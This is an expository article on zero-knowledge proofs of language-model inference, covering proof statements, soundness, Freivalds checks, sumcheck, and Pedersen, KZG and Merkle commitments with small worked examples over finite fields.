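# Commitments, Fiat–Shamir and grinding in zero-knowledge proofs of model inference

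## What a proof of inference claims and how it is checked

A proof of inference is a file that a provider attaches to an AI model's output. It lets the recipient check that a particular model produced that output from a given prompt. "Inference" means running a trained model. The recipient doesn't need a copy of the model or have to trust the company that ran it. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

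Proofs of inference are needed because providers host models on their own servers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a proof system for language models with public weights, points out that a client who sends a prompt to such a server gets back only text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider could do to save money: run a smaller model when the servers are busy, store the weights in a less precise number format, drop part of a long prompt, or return a cached answer to a similar question. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, and an attacker who tampers with the stream of tokens (the word fragments a model emits). Outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable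 inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security). In the worst case, a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves customers a biased one, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls "fairwashing".

A client can't check an inference by rerunning a large model, because the model does not fit on the client's machine. Many owners would also refuse to share the model, since its weights are extremely expensive to train and contain valuable intellectual property, as Wang (2025) notes in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*. Special hardware can attest to what it ran, but then the client has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. A cryptographic proof avoids both problems but takes considerable computing time.

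### The statement and the witness

Cryptographers divide the subject of a proof into a public part, the statement, and a secret part, the witness. The prover, who ran the model and makes the proof, has both, while the verifier, who checks the proof, has only the statement. A relation specifies which witnesses fit which statements.

In Solberg's version the statement has five components:

- a commitment C, a short value published in advance that fixes the weights without showing them
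- the decoding policy, meaning the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens at which the output must stop
- the prompt x
- the output y
- a nonce, here a random 256-bit number from the client, which goes into the seed for any random choice of tokens

The witness is the set of weights W, together with whatever opens the commitment. For a commitment that keeps the weights secret, the opening includes some secret randomness s. The relation then holds when

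C = Com(W; s) and y = F(W, x, policy, nonce),

where Com is the commitment function and F is the model together with its decoding rule. Fiore (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning*, describes the resulting routine in three steps: the provider commits to W once, proves the relation for each answer, and the client verifies.

Small omissions from the relation leave room for cheating. If it leaves out the stopping rule, any prefix of a valid answer also counts as valid, and a provider could cut replies short. The relation must also specify how to treat hidden instructions. Solberg's statement requires the client to see the full token sequence, including any system prompt the provider prepends. Song instead moves hidden prompts and hidden reasoning into the witness and has the provider commit to the hidden prompts in advance. Neither statement identifies the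 machine that did the work. Song says explicitly that the claim is about possessing a correct trace, the record of all intermediate values, and argues that recomputing such a trace later takes at least as much work as running the model honestly.

The client assumes that the provider may lie. In Song's threat model, the provider holds every key and all user data, chooses which requests to answer, and may discard failed proofs and try again. The provider assumes that the client wants the weights, and that anyone who receives the proof from the client may want them too. Both sides have to agree on the commitment C. Solberg has the client take C from a public registry, never from the server that answers the request, because a server that chose its own commitment could choose one that fits a false claim.

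### Four properties

Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier, except with small probability. Soundness means no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with small probability. Knowledge soundness means a prover who convinces the verifier must hold a witness, in the sense that an efficient algorithm with access to that prover could extract one. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, in the sense that an algorithm without the witness could produce proofs that nobody can tell from real ones.

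Soundness comes with a number, the soundness error:

ε = max Pr[the verifier accepts X].

The maximum is taken over all false statements X and all cheating provers, and the probability is over the verifier's random choices. Cryptographers usually express the error ε as −log₂ ε bits of security, so an error of one in a million is about 20 bits. In systems that rest on short commitments, the bound holds only against provers with limited computing power, so cryptographers often call these systems "arguments" and reserve "proof" for systems where it holds whatever the prover's computing power.

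Plain soundness, which guards only against proofs of false statements, is too weak for inference. Suppose C is 256 bits long and the model has 32 billion weights of 8 bits each. There are then roughly 2 to the power of 256 billion possible sets of weights but only 2²⁵⁶ possible commitments. A vast number of weight sets therefore share any given C, and some of them probably produce whatever output y the provider wants to pass off. The statement "there exist weights that match C and give y" is thus almost always true, so plain soundness rules out almost nothing. The client needs to know that the provider *holds* such weights. If the commitment is also binding, so that nobody can find a second set of weights to fit it, the weights the provider holds must be the ones behind the published C. Song asks for knowledge soundness for the same reason, that the claim is about what the provider has.

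In Fiore's summary, integrity comes from soundness and a binding commitment, and privacy comes from zero knowledge and a hiding commitment. Using a single commitment C for all clients also guarantees that the provider applies the same model to each of them.

Proving can be much faster if the goal is weaker. Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds by having the verifier follow a few random paths through the network from output to input and check only the neurons on those paths. Their formal framework covers a provider who swaps in a model that behaves substantially differently, but they test resistance to arbitrary cheating only by experiment. The protocol is also not zero-knowledge, because the prover reveals the opened values.

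### Integers, finite fields and hash functions

A proof needs an F with exactly one right answer, but a language model as providers normally run it can give different answers for the same input. It uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of operations. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000 because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. On a graphics processor, the order depends on the software routine and on how many requests the server handles together. The differences are tiny, but if one changes a single token, every later token can change too.

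Most inference proofs therefore concern an integer model, a version of the network that uses exact integer arithmetic. Solberg turns each weight into an integer between −127 and 127 and each activation (an intermediate value of the network) into a 24-bit integer. Scaling factors are powers of two, and fixed tables replace functions such as the exponential. Every rounding step has one permitted result.

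The proof then treats these integers as elements of a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The simplest kind, written F_p, consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and arithmetic in it replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. In F₇, for example, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 · 5 = 1, and −2 is the same element as 5. Computers can do this arithmetic without rounding. Nearly every step of these proofs also depends on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d over a field has at most d zeros.

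Translating integers into field elements can make different integers equal. In F₇, for example, 15 and 1 are the same element, so a prover could pass one off as the other. Solberg therefore has to show, for every step, that the true integers are too small to wrap around. Solberg's field has p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion, and the longest sums in a linear layer, which add 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers, stay below 2²⁹.

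Song objects to the whole approach because the provider doesn't run the integer model. The two models' outputs diverge on long sequences and wherever two tokens are nearly tied, and an honest provider who served the floating-point answer then cannot produce a valid proof. Worse, whether the provider can produce a proof depends on hidden activations, so refusals leak information. Solberg's answer is to make the provider serve the integer model itself, which reduces quality. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, the integer version's top-ranked token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions on a standard text set. Song leaves the production model unchanged, checks random samples of its steps against rounding tolerances, and accepts that some share of the computation may be wrong. Neither method yet gives a client an exact claim about the original model.

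The other ingredient is a cryptographic hash function, a public function that turns an input of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. Since there are more inputs than outputs, some inputs must share an output. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can find two such inputs with feasible effort. For a good 256-bit function, the best general search takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, far more than any computer can perform. Inference proofs use hash functions inside many commitments and as a source of random-looking numbers.

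### A model with one matrix

The basic trick is easiest to see on the smallest possible model, a single matrix. The prover has committed to a matrix W with n rows and m columns over F_p. It receives a vector x and claims that y = Wx. The verifier draws a vector r of n field elements uniformly at random and checks whether

r·y = (r·W)·x.

If y is right, both sides equal r·W·x for every r. If the prover instead sends a wrong vector, Wx + d, where the error d is not zero, the two sides differ by r·d, so the check passes exactly when r·d = 0. At least one entry of d, say dᵢ, is nonzero. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of rᵢ makes r·d = 0, because we can solve for rᵢ by dividing by dᵢ. One of the p equally likely values of rᵢ therefore lets the false claim through, so the soundness error is 1/p, regardless of the size of the matrix or how many entries the prover falsified.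 This method is called Freivalds' algorithm, after a 1977 paper.

Take p = 7, let W have the rows (2, 3) and (1, 5), and let x = (4, 6). The first entry of Wx is 8 + 18 = 26, which leaves 5 after division by 7. The second is 4 + 30 = 34, which leaves 6. The true output is therefore (5, 6). A cheating prover claims (6, 4) instead. Here is how the check comes out for three of the 49 possible vectors r:

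| r | r·y for the true (5, 6) | r·y for the false (6, 4) | (r·W)·x | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 6 | 5 | fails |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 5 | 6 | fails |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | passes |

The error is d = (1, 5), since 4 − 6 = −2 = 5 in this field. The false claim passes the check when r₁ + 5r₂ = 0, or r₁ = 2r₂. This holds for (0, 0), (2, 1), (4, 2), (6, 3), (1, 4), (3, 5) and (5, 6), which is 7 vectors out of 49, or one in seven.

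A one-in-seven chance is far too high in practice, and even Solberg's 31-bit prime lowers it only to one in 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore keeps the weights and activations in the small field, where arithmetic is fast, and draws the random values from larger fields, of about 2¹²⁴ and 2²⁴⁸ elements, that contain it.

The example leaves out one difficulty. Computing r·W takes as many multiplications as computing Wx, so a verifier who did it would save nothing, and a client who is not allowed to see W cannot do it at all. In a real proof, the prover supplies u = r·W, along with evidence that u comes from the committed matrix. The verifier then needs n multiplications for r·y and m for u·x. For the largest matrices in the layers of Qwen2.5-32B, which measure 5,120 by 27,648, that means 32,768 multiplications instead of roughly 142 million, plus the work of checking the evidence for u.

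### From one product to a whole network

Practical systems also use fewer random numbers to form r. For a vector of two entries, the verifier can draw one random number ρ and set r = (1 − ρ, ρ). Then r·y is a polynomial in ρ that equals the first entry of y at ρ = 0 and the second at ρ = 1. In the example, the false claim now passes the check only if ρ = 5. For a vector with 2ᵏ entries, the same construction needs k random numbers, and the probability of error is at most k/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Fiore calls the value r·y a fingerprint of the vector. It is a single field element, and two different vectors almost never share one at a random point. The same principle underlies the simplest protocol in Verified-zkEVM's *Formally Verified SNARKs in Lean*, where the verifier compares two polynomials of degree at most d at one random point and errs with probability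 at most d/|F|.

The sumcheck protocol extends this check to a long sum. It proves that a polynomial g in n variables, summed over all 2ⁿ assignments of 0 or 1 to the variables, gives a claimed total c. The prover first sends the one-variable polynomial left after summing out every variable but the first. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to c, draws a random challenge, and takes the value at that point as the new claim, now about a sum with one variable fewer. After n such rounds, the remaining claim is about g at a single random point. If g has degree at most d in each variable, a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most d/|F| in any round, and at most nd/|F| over all of them. Since each entry of a matrix product is a sum, sumcheck can turn a claim about the fingerprint of y into claims about the fingerprints of W and x. The GKR protocol,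 named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, works backwards through a layered computation, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input, until the remaining claims are about the prompt and the weights. The verifier can compute the prompt's fingerprint, but the prover must open the weights' fingerprint from the commitment. Rounding and other non-linear steps use lookup tables, which need their own rounds. Solberg puts the number of challenges in one proof at about a million, and a prover who starts from a false claim needs only one of them to turn it into a true one.

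### Where a cheating prover can get in

The algebra above is unconditional, but it assumes that W is fixed, that the prover could not predict the challenge, and that the prover gets only one try. Each assumption can fail in the 2-by-2 example.

If nothing ties the prover to W, it can pass the check with the false output y = (6, 4). Suppose the challenge is r = (3, 2). The honest value of u = r·W is (1, 5), which fails the check because u·x is 6 while r·y is 5. But a prover free to choose u can send (3, 0) instead. Then u·x = 12 = 5 mod 7, and the check passes. To prevent this, the commitment must bind the prover to one matrix before the challenge exists.

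If the prover learns r = (3, 2) before it sends an output, it can leave W unchanged and choose a false output that passes the check. For example, y = (0, 3) is false, but r·y = 6, which is also what the honest u gives. So the challenge must come after the claim, from a source the prover does not control. A verifier who is present can send random numbers. If strangers will check the proof months later, no verifier is there to send them, so the challenge is computed by hashing the prover's own messages.

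A prover who computes the challenges alone can also retry with little effort. A false output passes each attempt with probability 1/7, so at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (6/7)¹⁰, about 79%. A live verifier would see the failed attempts, but a prover working alone can discard them and publish only the one that passed. A per-attempt error of ε therefore guarantees only an error of at most Qε against a prover who can make Q attempts.

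## Binding: fixing the weights

In the two-by-two example, a prover who could choose u = r·W freely got the false output (6, 4) accepted by sending (3, 0) instead of (1, 5). A binding commitment prevents this because the prover cannot open it to two different sets of weights. Inference proofs use three main kinds of commitment, each binding for a different reason.

### The binding game

Cryptographers define binding as a game against a forger. A setup procedure first produces a public key ck, which contains the fixed values that the commitment function needs. The forger receives ck and outputs a commitment C with two openings, (W, s) and (W′, s′). It wins if

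W ≠ W′ and Com(ck, W; s) = C = Com(ck, W′; s′).

Fiore also defines binding as the impossibility of opening one commitment to two different values. The definition has to let the forger choose everything, including the first set of weights, because the provider computes C and could prepare it with a second set in mind. For a good 256-bit hash function, this freedom cuts the forger's work from about 2²⁵⁶ evaluations, to match the hash of a given input, to about 2¹²⁸, to find any two inputs with the same hash.

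A commitment is perfectly binding if no winning output exists, so even a forger with unlimited computing power loses. It is computationally binding if winning outputs exist but an efficient forger has only a negligible chance of finding one. Under perfect binding, no two sets of weights can share a commitment, so the commitment must be at least as long as the weights, which is 32 GB for 32 billion 8-bit weights. Any shorter commitment is therefore computationally binding at best. Its security depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, and the usual argument for it is a reduction, a proof that anyone who wins the game could also solve that problem.

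### Binding a vector and binding an evaluation

In this game the forger reveals all the weights, but in a real proof the verifier learns only the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes them. To open a polynomial commitment C at a point r, the prover sends a value v with a short proof π, and the verifier checks both against C. The commitment has evaluation binding if no efficient forger can output C, a point r and two accepted pairs (v, π) and (v′, π′) with v ≠ v′.

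*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) defines the same property for single entries of a vector and calls it position binding. Its wording rules out any two different valid pairs of value and proof for the same entry, which is stricter than necessary because two valid proofs of the same value do no harm.

Evaluation binding implies binding of the whole vector, because a forger with two sets of weights that share the commitment C could honestly open C to two different values at a point where their fingerprints differ. The converse fails, because a badly designed opening procedure might accept false values even when nobody can find a second vector for C.

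Evaluation binding rules out two answers at the same point, but it does not guarantee that the answers at different points all come from one polynomial. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger condition. If the commitment to a weight table W is fixed before anyone draws r, an efficient prover can get a value other than the true one accepted with probability at most ε_eval. In that paper's protocol, a trusted registrar computes the commitment, so W certainly exists. If the provider computes it instead, the client also needs extractability. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the existence of an algorithm that, given full access to the prover's state, recovers the committed polynomial from any accepted opening.

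### Pedersen vector commitments

Pedersen commitments use a group, which is a set of elements that one can multiply and divide. The group has a prime number p of elements, which in practice are points on an elliptic curve. Raising an element g to a power x is easy in such a group, but nobody knows a fast way to recover x from g and gˣ on an ordinary computer. Recovering x is called the discrete logarithm problem.

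Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, a system that proves the training of a network rather than inference, commit to a list of numbers S₀, …, S_{d−1} as

com = hˢ · g₀^{S₀} · g₁^{S₁} · … · g_{d−1}^{S_{d−1}}.

The bases h and g₀, …, g_{d−1} are random public group elements. The exponent s is a blinder, which keeps the numbers secret. The result is a single group element, however long the list is.

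A tiny group shows how this works. Modulo 29, the successive powers of 16 are 16, 24, 7, 25, 23, 20 and 1, and then they repeat. These seven numbers form a group in which exponents behave like elements of F₇. Let g₀ = 16 and g₁ = 7, and leave out the blinder. The two rows of the example matrix, (2, 3) and (1, 5), then have the commitments

16² · 7³ = 25 and 16¹ · 7⁵ = 24.

Pedersen commitments are homomorphic, meaning that multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the vectors. The verifier can therefore compute the commitment to u = r·W without seeing W. For r = (3, 2), this commitment is 25³ · 24² = 24. The honest u = (1, 5) has the same commitment, but the forged u = (3, 0) has the commitment 16³ = 7, so the verifier rejects it.

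Now suppose the forger knows that the discrete logarithm of g₁ to the base g₀ is 3, since 7 = 16³. The commitment to (u₀, u₁) is then 16 to the power u₀ + 3u₁. The forger needs u₀ + 3u₁ = 2 to match the commitment and 4u₀ + 6u₁ = 5 to make the false output pass. The solution to these two linear equations is u = (4, 4), which the verifier accepts because 16⁴ · 7⁴ is also 24. In a group of seven elements, anyone can read the logarithm off the list of powers. In a well-chosen elliptic-curve group with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, the best known classical methods take about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the logarithm.

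The reduction runs in the other direction and shows that a forger has no easier route. Suppose someone wants to find x from g and y = gˣ. They construct each base as g^{aᵢ} · y^{bᵢ} with random aᵢ and bᵢ, and give the bases to the forger. If the forger returns two openings of one commitment, let dᵢ be the differences between their entries, with the blinder counted as one more entry. Since the commitments are equal,

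Σ aᵢdᵢ + x · Σ bᵢdᵢ = 0.

This gives x unless Σ bᵢdᵢ is zero. The bases reveal nothing about the bᵢ, so the sum is zero with probability 1/p. Breaking binding is therefore essentially as hard as computing discrete logarithms.

The setup needs no secret. Anyone can derive the bases by hashing a public phrase into the group, and then nobody knows how one base relates to another. But the verifier's work grows with the length of the vector, so Sun and colleagues use a variant called Hyrax, which arranges the d entries in a square and commits to each row separately, as in the example. The commitment's size and the verifier's time then grow with √d, and the opening proof grows with log d.

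### KZG and the setup secret

KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, also consist of a single group element, and the verifier can check an opening quickly. However, their setup requires someone to create a secret and then destroy it.

The setup draws a random number τ, publishes g, g^τ, g^{τ²} and so on up to the required degree, and deletes τ. The prover turns the weights into a polynomial f. They can be its coefficients or, as in the version that Baser and colleagues describe, its values at fixed points. By combining the published powers, the prover computes

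C = g^{f(τ)}

and so evaluates f at a point that nobody knows.

To prove that f(ω) = y, the prover uses the fact that f(X) − y is divisible by X − ω exactly when the claim is true. It computes the quotient q(X) = (f(X) − y)/(X − ω) and sends π = g^{q(τ)}. The verifier wants to check that f(τ) − y = q(τ) · (τ − ω), but it only has these numbers as exponents and cannot multiply two of them together. A pairing solves this. It is a function e on certain elliptic-curve groups with e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)^{ab}, so one multiplication of exponents becomes possible. The check is

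e(C · g^{−y}, g) = e(π, g^{τ−ω}).

A forger who knows τ can open C to any value at all, because it can divide by τ − ω directly:

π = (C · g^{−y})^{1/(τ−ω)}.

In F₇, let f(X) = 2 + 3X and τ = 3, so that f(τ) = 11 = 4. The true value at ω = 1 is 5. The honest quotient is 3, and the check holds because 4 − 5 = 3 · (3 − 1) modulo 7. To claim the value 2 instead, the forger solves 4 − 2 = q · (3 − 1), gets q = 1 and sends π = g, which the verifier accepts.

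Without τ, the forger faces a hard problem. If it finds two different polynomials f and f′ with the same commitment, then f(τ) = f′(τ), so τ is a root of f − f′. Finding the roots of a polynomial over a finite field is easy, so the forger would recover τ from the public values. If it opens C at one point ω to two values y and y′, dividing one check by the other gives

g^{1/(τ−ω)} = (π/π′)^{1/(y′−y)}.

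Under the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, nobody can compute such an element from the published powers, even with a free choice of ω. This is a stronger assumption than the hardness of discrete logarithms, since anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could get τ from g^τ.

Nobody can prove that they have deleted a number, so KZG setups are usually ceremonies in which many participants each contribute a random factor to τ. The result is safe if at least one of them deletes their factor. The prototype of Liang and colleagues generates the secrets locally and erases them. They advise replacing it in production with an audited scheme that has a stated ceremony and assumption.

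Their version also adapts KZG to the multivariate polynomials in sumcheck. It uses one secret and one quotient per variable, so an opening for a table of 2ᵐ entries takes 32 + 48m bytes. Each 5,120-by-27,648 matrix in the layers of Qwen2.5-32B has 2²⁸ entries once its dimensions are padded to powers of two, so an opening takes 1,376 bytes. The public parameters contain 2²⁹ − 1 group elements, or about 26 GB at 48 bytes each.

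### Merkle trees over encoded weights

A Merkle tree needs only a hash function. The prover hashes each entry of a list, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To open one entry, the prover sends the entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root.

Binding here depends only on the collision resistance of BLAKE3, the hash function in Solberg's trees. Solberg shows that a forger who opens the same position to two different contents always produces a collision. Both paths end at the same root, so somewhere along them two different inputs must have the same hash. Conversely, a forger who has a collision can build the tree with one input and later open it with the other.

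The tree binds entries individually, but the proof needs a fingerprint of all of them. If the tree held the raw weights, a verifier who checked a few entries would almost certainly miss a change to a single weight. The prover therefore encodes the weights first, so that changing one weight changes a large fraction of the entries.

The usual encoding is a Reed–Solomon code. It treats k weights as the coefficients of a polynomial f of degree less than k and lists the values of f at n points as a codeword. Two different such polynomials agree at most at k − 1 points, so any two codewords differ in at least n − k + 1 positions. Solberg encodes columns of up to 2²³ values as codewords of twice the length.

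For an example with k = 2 and n = 4, take the row (2, 3) over F₇ again. The polynomial is f(X) = 2 + 3X, and its values at 1, −1, 2 and −2 form the codeword

(5, 6, 1, 3).

The other row, (1, 5), has the codeword (6, 3, 4, 5). Any two codewords of this code differ in at least three of the four positions.

The hash function accepts any four symbols, though, and a cheating provider could build its tree on

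(5, 6, 4, 5),

which combines the first half of one codeword with the second half of the other. The root binds the provider to this string, but the string isn't the encoding of any weights. It agrees in two positions with the codeword of (2, 3) and in two with that of (1, 5). It also agrees in two positions with the codewords of (6, 6), (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 1). Such a provider would like to decide later which of the six rows it has committed to.

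### How a proximity test works

Opening symbols and checking that they fit together is an inefficient way to detect the mixed string. In the example, any two symbols lie on some line, so the verifier would need to open at least three. For a column of 2²³ weights, it would need to open more than eight million.

A proximity test avoids this by repeatedly halving the problem. Every polynomial splits into a part with even powers and a part with odd powers. If a and b are the symbols at the points ω and −ω, the values of the two parts are

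even = (a + b)/2 and odd = (a − b)/(2ω).

The verifier draws a random challenge ρ, and each pair of symbols folds into one:

(1 − ρ) · even + ρ · odd.

If the original string was a codeword, the folded string is a codeword for half as many weights. The prover commits to the folded string, and the two sides repeat the folding until a constant or a very short string is left. The verifier then opens some randomly chosen pairs and checks that the prover folded them correctly.

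The example needs only one fold. Both pairs of the honest codeword, (5, 6) and (1, 3), have even part 2 and odd part 3. With ρ = 4, each folds to (1 − 4) · 2 + 4 · 3 = 6, so the prover sends the constant 6, which is also the fingerprint of (2, 3) at the point 4. Solberg uses a protocol called BaseFold, which exploits this by using the same folds to test the string and evaluate the committed polynomial.

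For ρ = 4, the mixed string's first pair, (5, 6), folds to 6 as before, but its second pair, (4, 5), has parts 1 and 5 and folds to 3. The two results are equal only for ρ = 5, one of the seven possible challenges. The provider can send 6 and pretend that the row is (2, 3), or send 3 and pretend that it is (1, 5). Either way, querying a random pair exposes the error with probability 1/2, and ten independent queries would all miss it about once in a thousand tries.

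### What "the committed weights" means

The test shows that the string is close to some codeword, but cannot show that it is exactly one. Solberg's verifier opens 153 random leaves, each with four neighbouring symbols from every column. If a column of 2²⁴ symbols contains a single wrong one, the verifier has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of opening it. "The committed weights" therefore has to mean the weights that a nearby codeword encodes.

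If the string is close enough, only one codeword qualifies. In the example, (5, 6, 1, 0) has one wrong symbol, and the only codeword within distance one is (5, 6, 1, 3), so the committed row is still (2, 3). In a long code that doubles the length, at most one codeword can differ from a given string in fewer than a quarter of the positions. Somewhat beyond a quarter, there may be a short list of codewords. Solberg's analysis allows for these lists, which lets him prove soundness with fewer queries. His lemma therefore limits the chance that a claim is accepted if it is false for *every* codeword close to the committed string. On that wording, a provider could use one set of weights from the list for one client and a different set for another.

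In practice this would almost never work. A string between two codewords differs from at least one of them in at least a quarter of its positions. If the provider uses that codeword, all 153 queries miss the errors with probability at most about (3/4)¹⁵³, or 2⁻⁶³, unless a folding challenge happens to favour the provider. A provider whose proofs pass at least half the time must have committed to a string with errors in fewer than one leaf in 200, and such a string is close to only one codeword. For an open model, anyone can also recompute the root from the published weights and confirm that the string is an exact codeword.

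Solberg reasonably concludes from the collision argument that a proof is bound to one set of weights, but that argument fixes only the string. Showing that the string determines one set of weights also requires the distance between codewords and the proximity test. Neither shows whether the weights are valid or belong to the model that the provider advertises.

### Linking an existing commitment to a proof

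A provider may have published its commitment before it chose a proof system, perhaps for an audit of the model. Many proof systems commit to the weights again internally, in a different order and mixed with intermediate values. The provider then has to prove that the weights used in the proof are the ones committed to in the published C. Otherwise it could publish a commitment to one model and run another.

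The obvious method is to recompute C inside the proof. This is slow because hash functions and elliptic-curve operations translate into many field operations. Lycklama and colleagues found that for some models these checks took more than 90% of the prover's time, even with a hash function designed for proofs.

An alternative called Lunar compares the internal and published commitments directly. It assumes that the weights lie next to each other in the proof's internal table, which efficient systems do not guarantee. Each gap or change of order needs extra proofs. For MobileNet, a small image classifier, Lunar would need 20 proofs to align the weights and another 20 to link them.

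*Artemis* replaces all this with a comparison at one random point. Let w be the polynomial behind the published commitment and w′ the polynomial formed from the weights inside the proof. The steps are:

1. The prover commits to the weights it uses inside the proof.
2. The verifier draws a random point β.
3. The prover computes w′(β) inside the proof.
4. The prover opens the published commitment at β, and the verifier checks that the two values agree.

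If w and w′ are different polynomials of degree at most d, the check misses the difference with probability at most d/|F|. For example, if the commitment is to 2 + 3X but the proof uses 1 + 5X, their values over F₇ agree only at β = 4. As with r in the two-by-two example, the challenge must come after the prover's commitment. In the full protocol, a random mask hides the value, and a second challenge combines several commitments into one check.

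For the image classifier VGG, Lycklama and colleagues report that this reduces the overhead of the commitment checks from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1. For GPT-2, evaluating the polynomial by Horner's method, as w₀ + β(w₁ + β(w₂ + …)), reduced total proving time by 22% compared with storing all the powers of β.

*Artemis* needs a homomorphic polynomial commitment, such as KZG or IPA, a transparent scheme (one with no secret setup) built on Pedersen commitments. Merkle trees don't qualify because combining two hashes does not produce a hash of the sum of their inputs. Solberg's system avoids the problem because each proof opens the published trees directly. A provider who has published a Merkle root in some other format would have to recompute the hashes inside the proof or publish a new root and show that it matches the old one.

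### Size, setup and quantum computers

The choice between the three families is mostly a choice of which cost to accept:

| | Pedersen (Hyrax) | KZG | Merkle tree over a Reed–Solomon code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding assumption | discrete logarithm | strong Diffie–Hellman | collision resistance |
| Secret in the setup | none | τ, which someone must destroy | none |
| Commitment size | about 6 MB for 32 billion weights | 48 bytes per weight table | 32 bytes |
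| Link to an existing commitment | one random evaluation, in the IPA variant | one random evaluation | none if the proof uses the same trees; otherwise hashing inside the proof |
| Binding against a large quantum computer | fails | fails | holds, with a smaller margin |

The figure for Hyrax assumes one square matrix of about 180,000 rows and 32 bytes per group element. A Merkle root is much smaller, but its openings are large. In Solberg's system every query opens every committed column, which is largely why a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 134.8 MiB.

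A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms efficiently with Shor's algorithm. It could then find the relations between Pedersen bases, as the forger did in the seven-element group, or calculate τ from the public KZG parameters. A careful ceremony wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker wouldn't need anyone's deleted secret. No comparable attack on good hash functions is known. The best general quantum search for collisions would reduce the work for a 256-bit hash from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁸⁵ evaluations, but it would need an enormous memory, and a longer hash would restore the security margin.

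A proof that a client verified before such machines existed is still good evidence if the client can show when they verified it, because nobody could have forged it at the time. But an old Pedersen or KZG commitment would no longer tie the provider to its weights in new proofs, so the provider would have to replace it before the machines exist.

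## What binding does not show about the committed weights

A binding commitment stops a provider from changing its weights later, but it doesn't restrict which weights the provider commits to. The weights may be too large for the proof's arithmetic, in which case a valid proof can certify a false output. A proof can address this by checking the size of the weights. The weights may also be valid but belong to a different model from the one the provider advertises. The proof alone can't detect this, because whether a set of weights is Qwen2.5-32B depends on facts outside the proof.

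### Weights that are too large

In Solberg's system, the guarantee that no integer wraps around modulo p depends on every weight lying between −127 and 127. His soundness theorem covers only commitments to such weights, but the proof never checks that the committed weights are in this range.

A small prime shows what can go wrong. Let p = 31, and suppose that weights and activations must lie between −2 and 2. A neuron adds two products to get a sum a, divides it by 4 and rounds to the nearest integer c. The prover supplies c, and the verifier checks that c is one of the eight integers from −4 to 3 and that

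a + 2 − 4c

is 0, 1, 2 or 3 modulo 31. With permitted weights, a lies between −8 and 8, and exactly one c passes. For a = 7, for example, it is c = 2.

Now suppose the provider commits to the weights (6, 1). The activations (2, 1) give a = 13, which rounds to 3, and c = 3 passes because 13 + 2 − 12 = 3. But c = −4 passes too, because 13 + 2 + 16 = 31, which is 0 modulo 31. The provider can therefore prove two different outputs for the same weights and input without breaking the commitment.

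The same thing happens with Solberg's rounding check and 31-bit prime p. A single weight of 2²³ times an activation of 127 is exactly (p − 1)/2. If the model then divides by 2¹⁰, the check accepts both 1,040,384 and −1,040,384. Permitted weights keep the sums in a linear layer below 2²⁹, where only one answer passes. Such errors are easy to overlook. During development, a randomised search found false values that passed another of Solberg's rounding steps, and he added a bound to exclude them.

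A larger field leaves more room for encoded integers but doesn't ensure that the committed weights are in range. Liang and colleagues use a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements, and a committed weight could be any of them. They still need a public limit B below p/2 on the size of every encoded integer, and somebody has to check that the weights are within that limit.

### Proving the range once

Anyone can read an open model's weights and check their range, but only the provider can do this for a closed model, and the client doesn't trust the provider. Solberg proposes, but has not built, a one-time range proof for each model release, in which the prover would look up every weight in a public table of permitted values. That takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ lookups for a model with 32 billion weights, whereas a single proof for a 16,384-token sequence already contains 7.2 × 10¹¹, about 22 times as many. The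 computation is therefore manageable, but the range proof would have to be zero-knowledge, and his current system is not.

The prover would also have to split the lookups into batches. The lookup argument adds up the fraction 1/(Z − v) for every value v, at a random point Z, and compares the total with a similar sum over the table. In F_p, p copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so an illegal weight that occurred exactly p times would go unnoticed. Solberg limits each batch to 2³⁰ lookups, about half of p, so the weights would fill 31 batches.

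Song takes a more thorough approach in FlashProve-Next, where the provider publishes a setup proof together with the commitment. The provider commits to the weights twice: as the bit strings that it says its servers use, and as the integers that later proofs will use. Each row of integers shares one scaling exponent. The setup proof shows, without revealing any weights, that

- every bit string is a valid code in the declared number format
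- the integers are the correct decoding of the bit strings
- every integer is smaller than 2²² in absolute value
- each row has the largest exponent that respects this limit, so the provider cannot scale a row down and lose precision
- the accompanying tables, such as those for error tolerances and the layout of the layers, are consistent with the weights.

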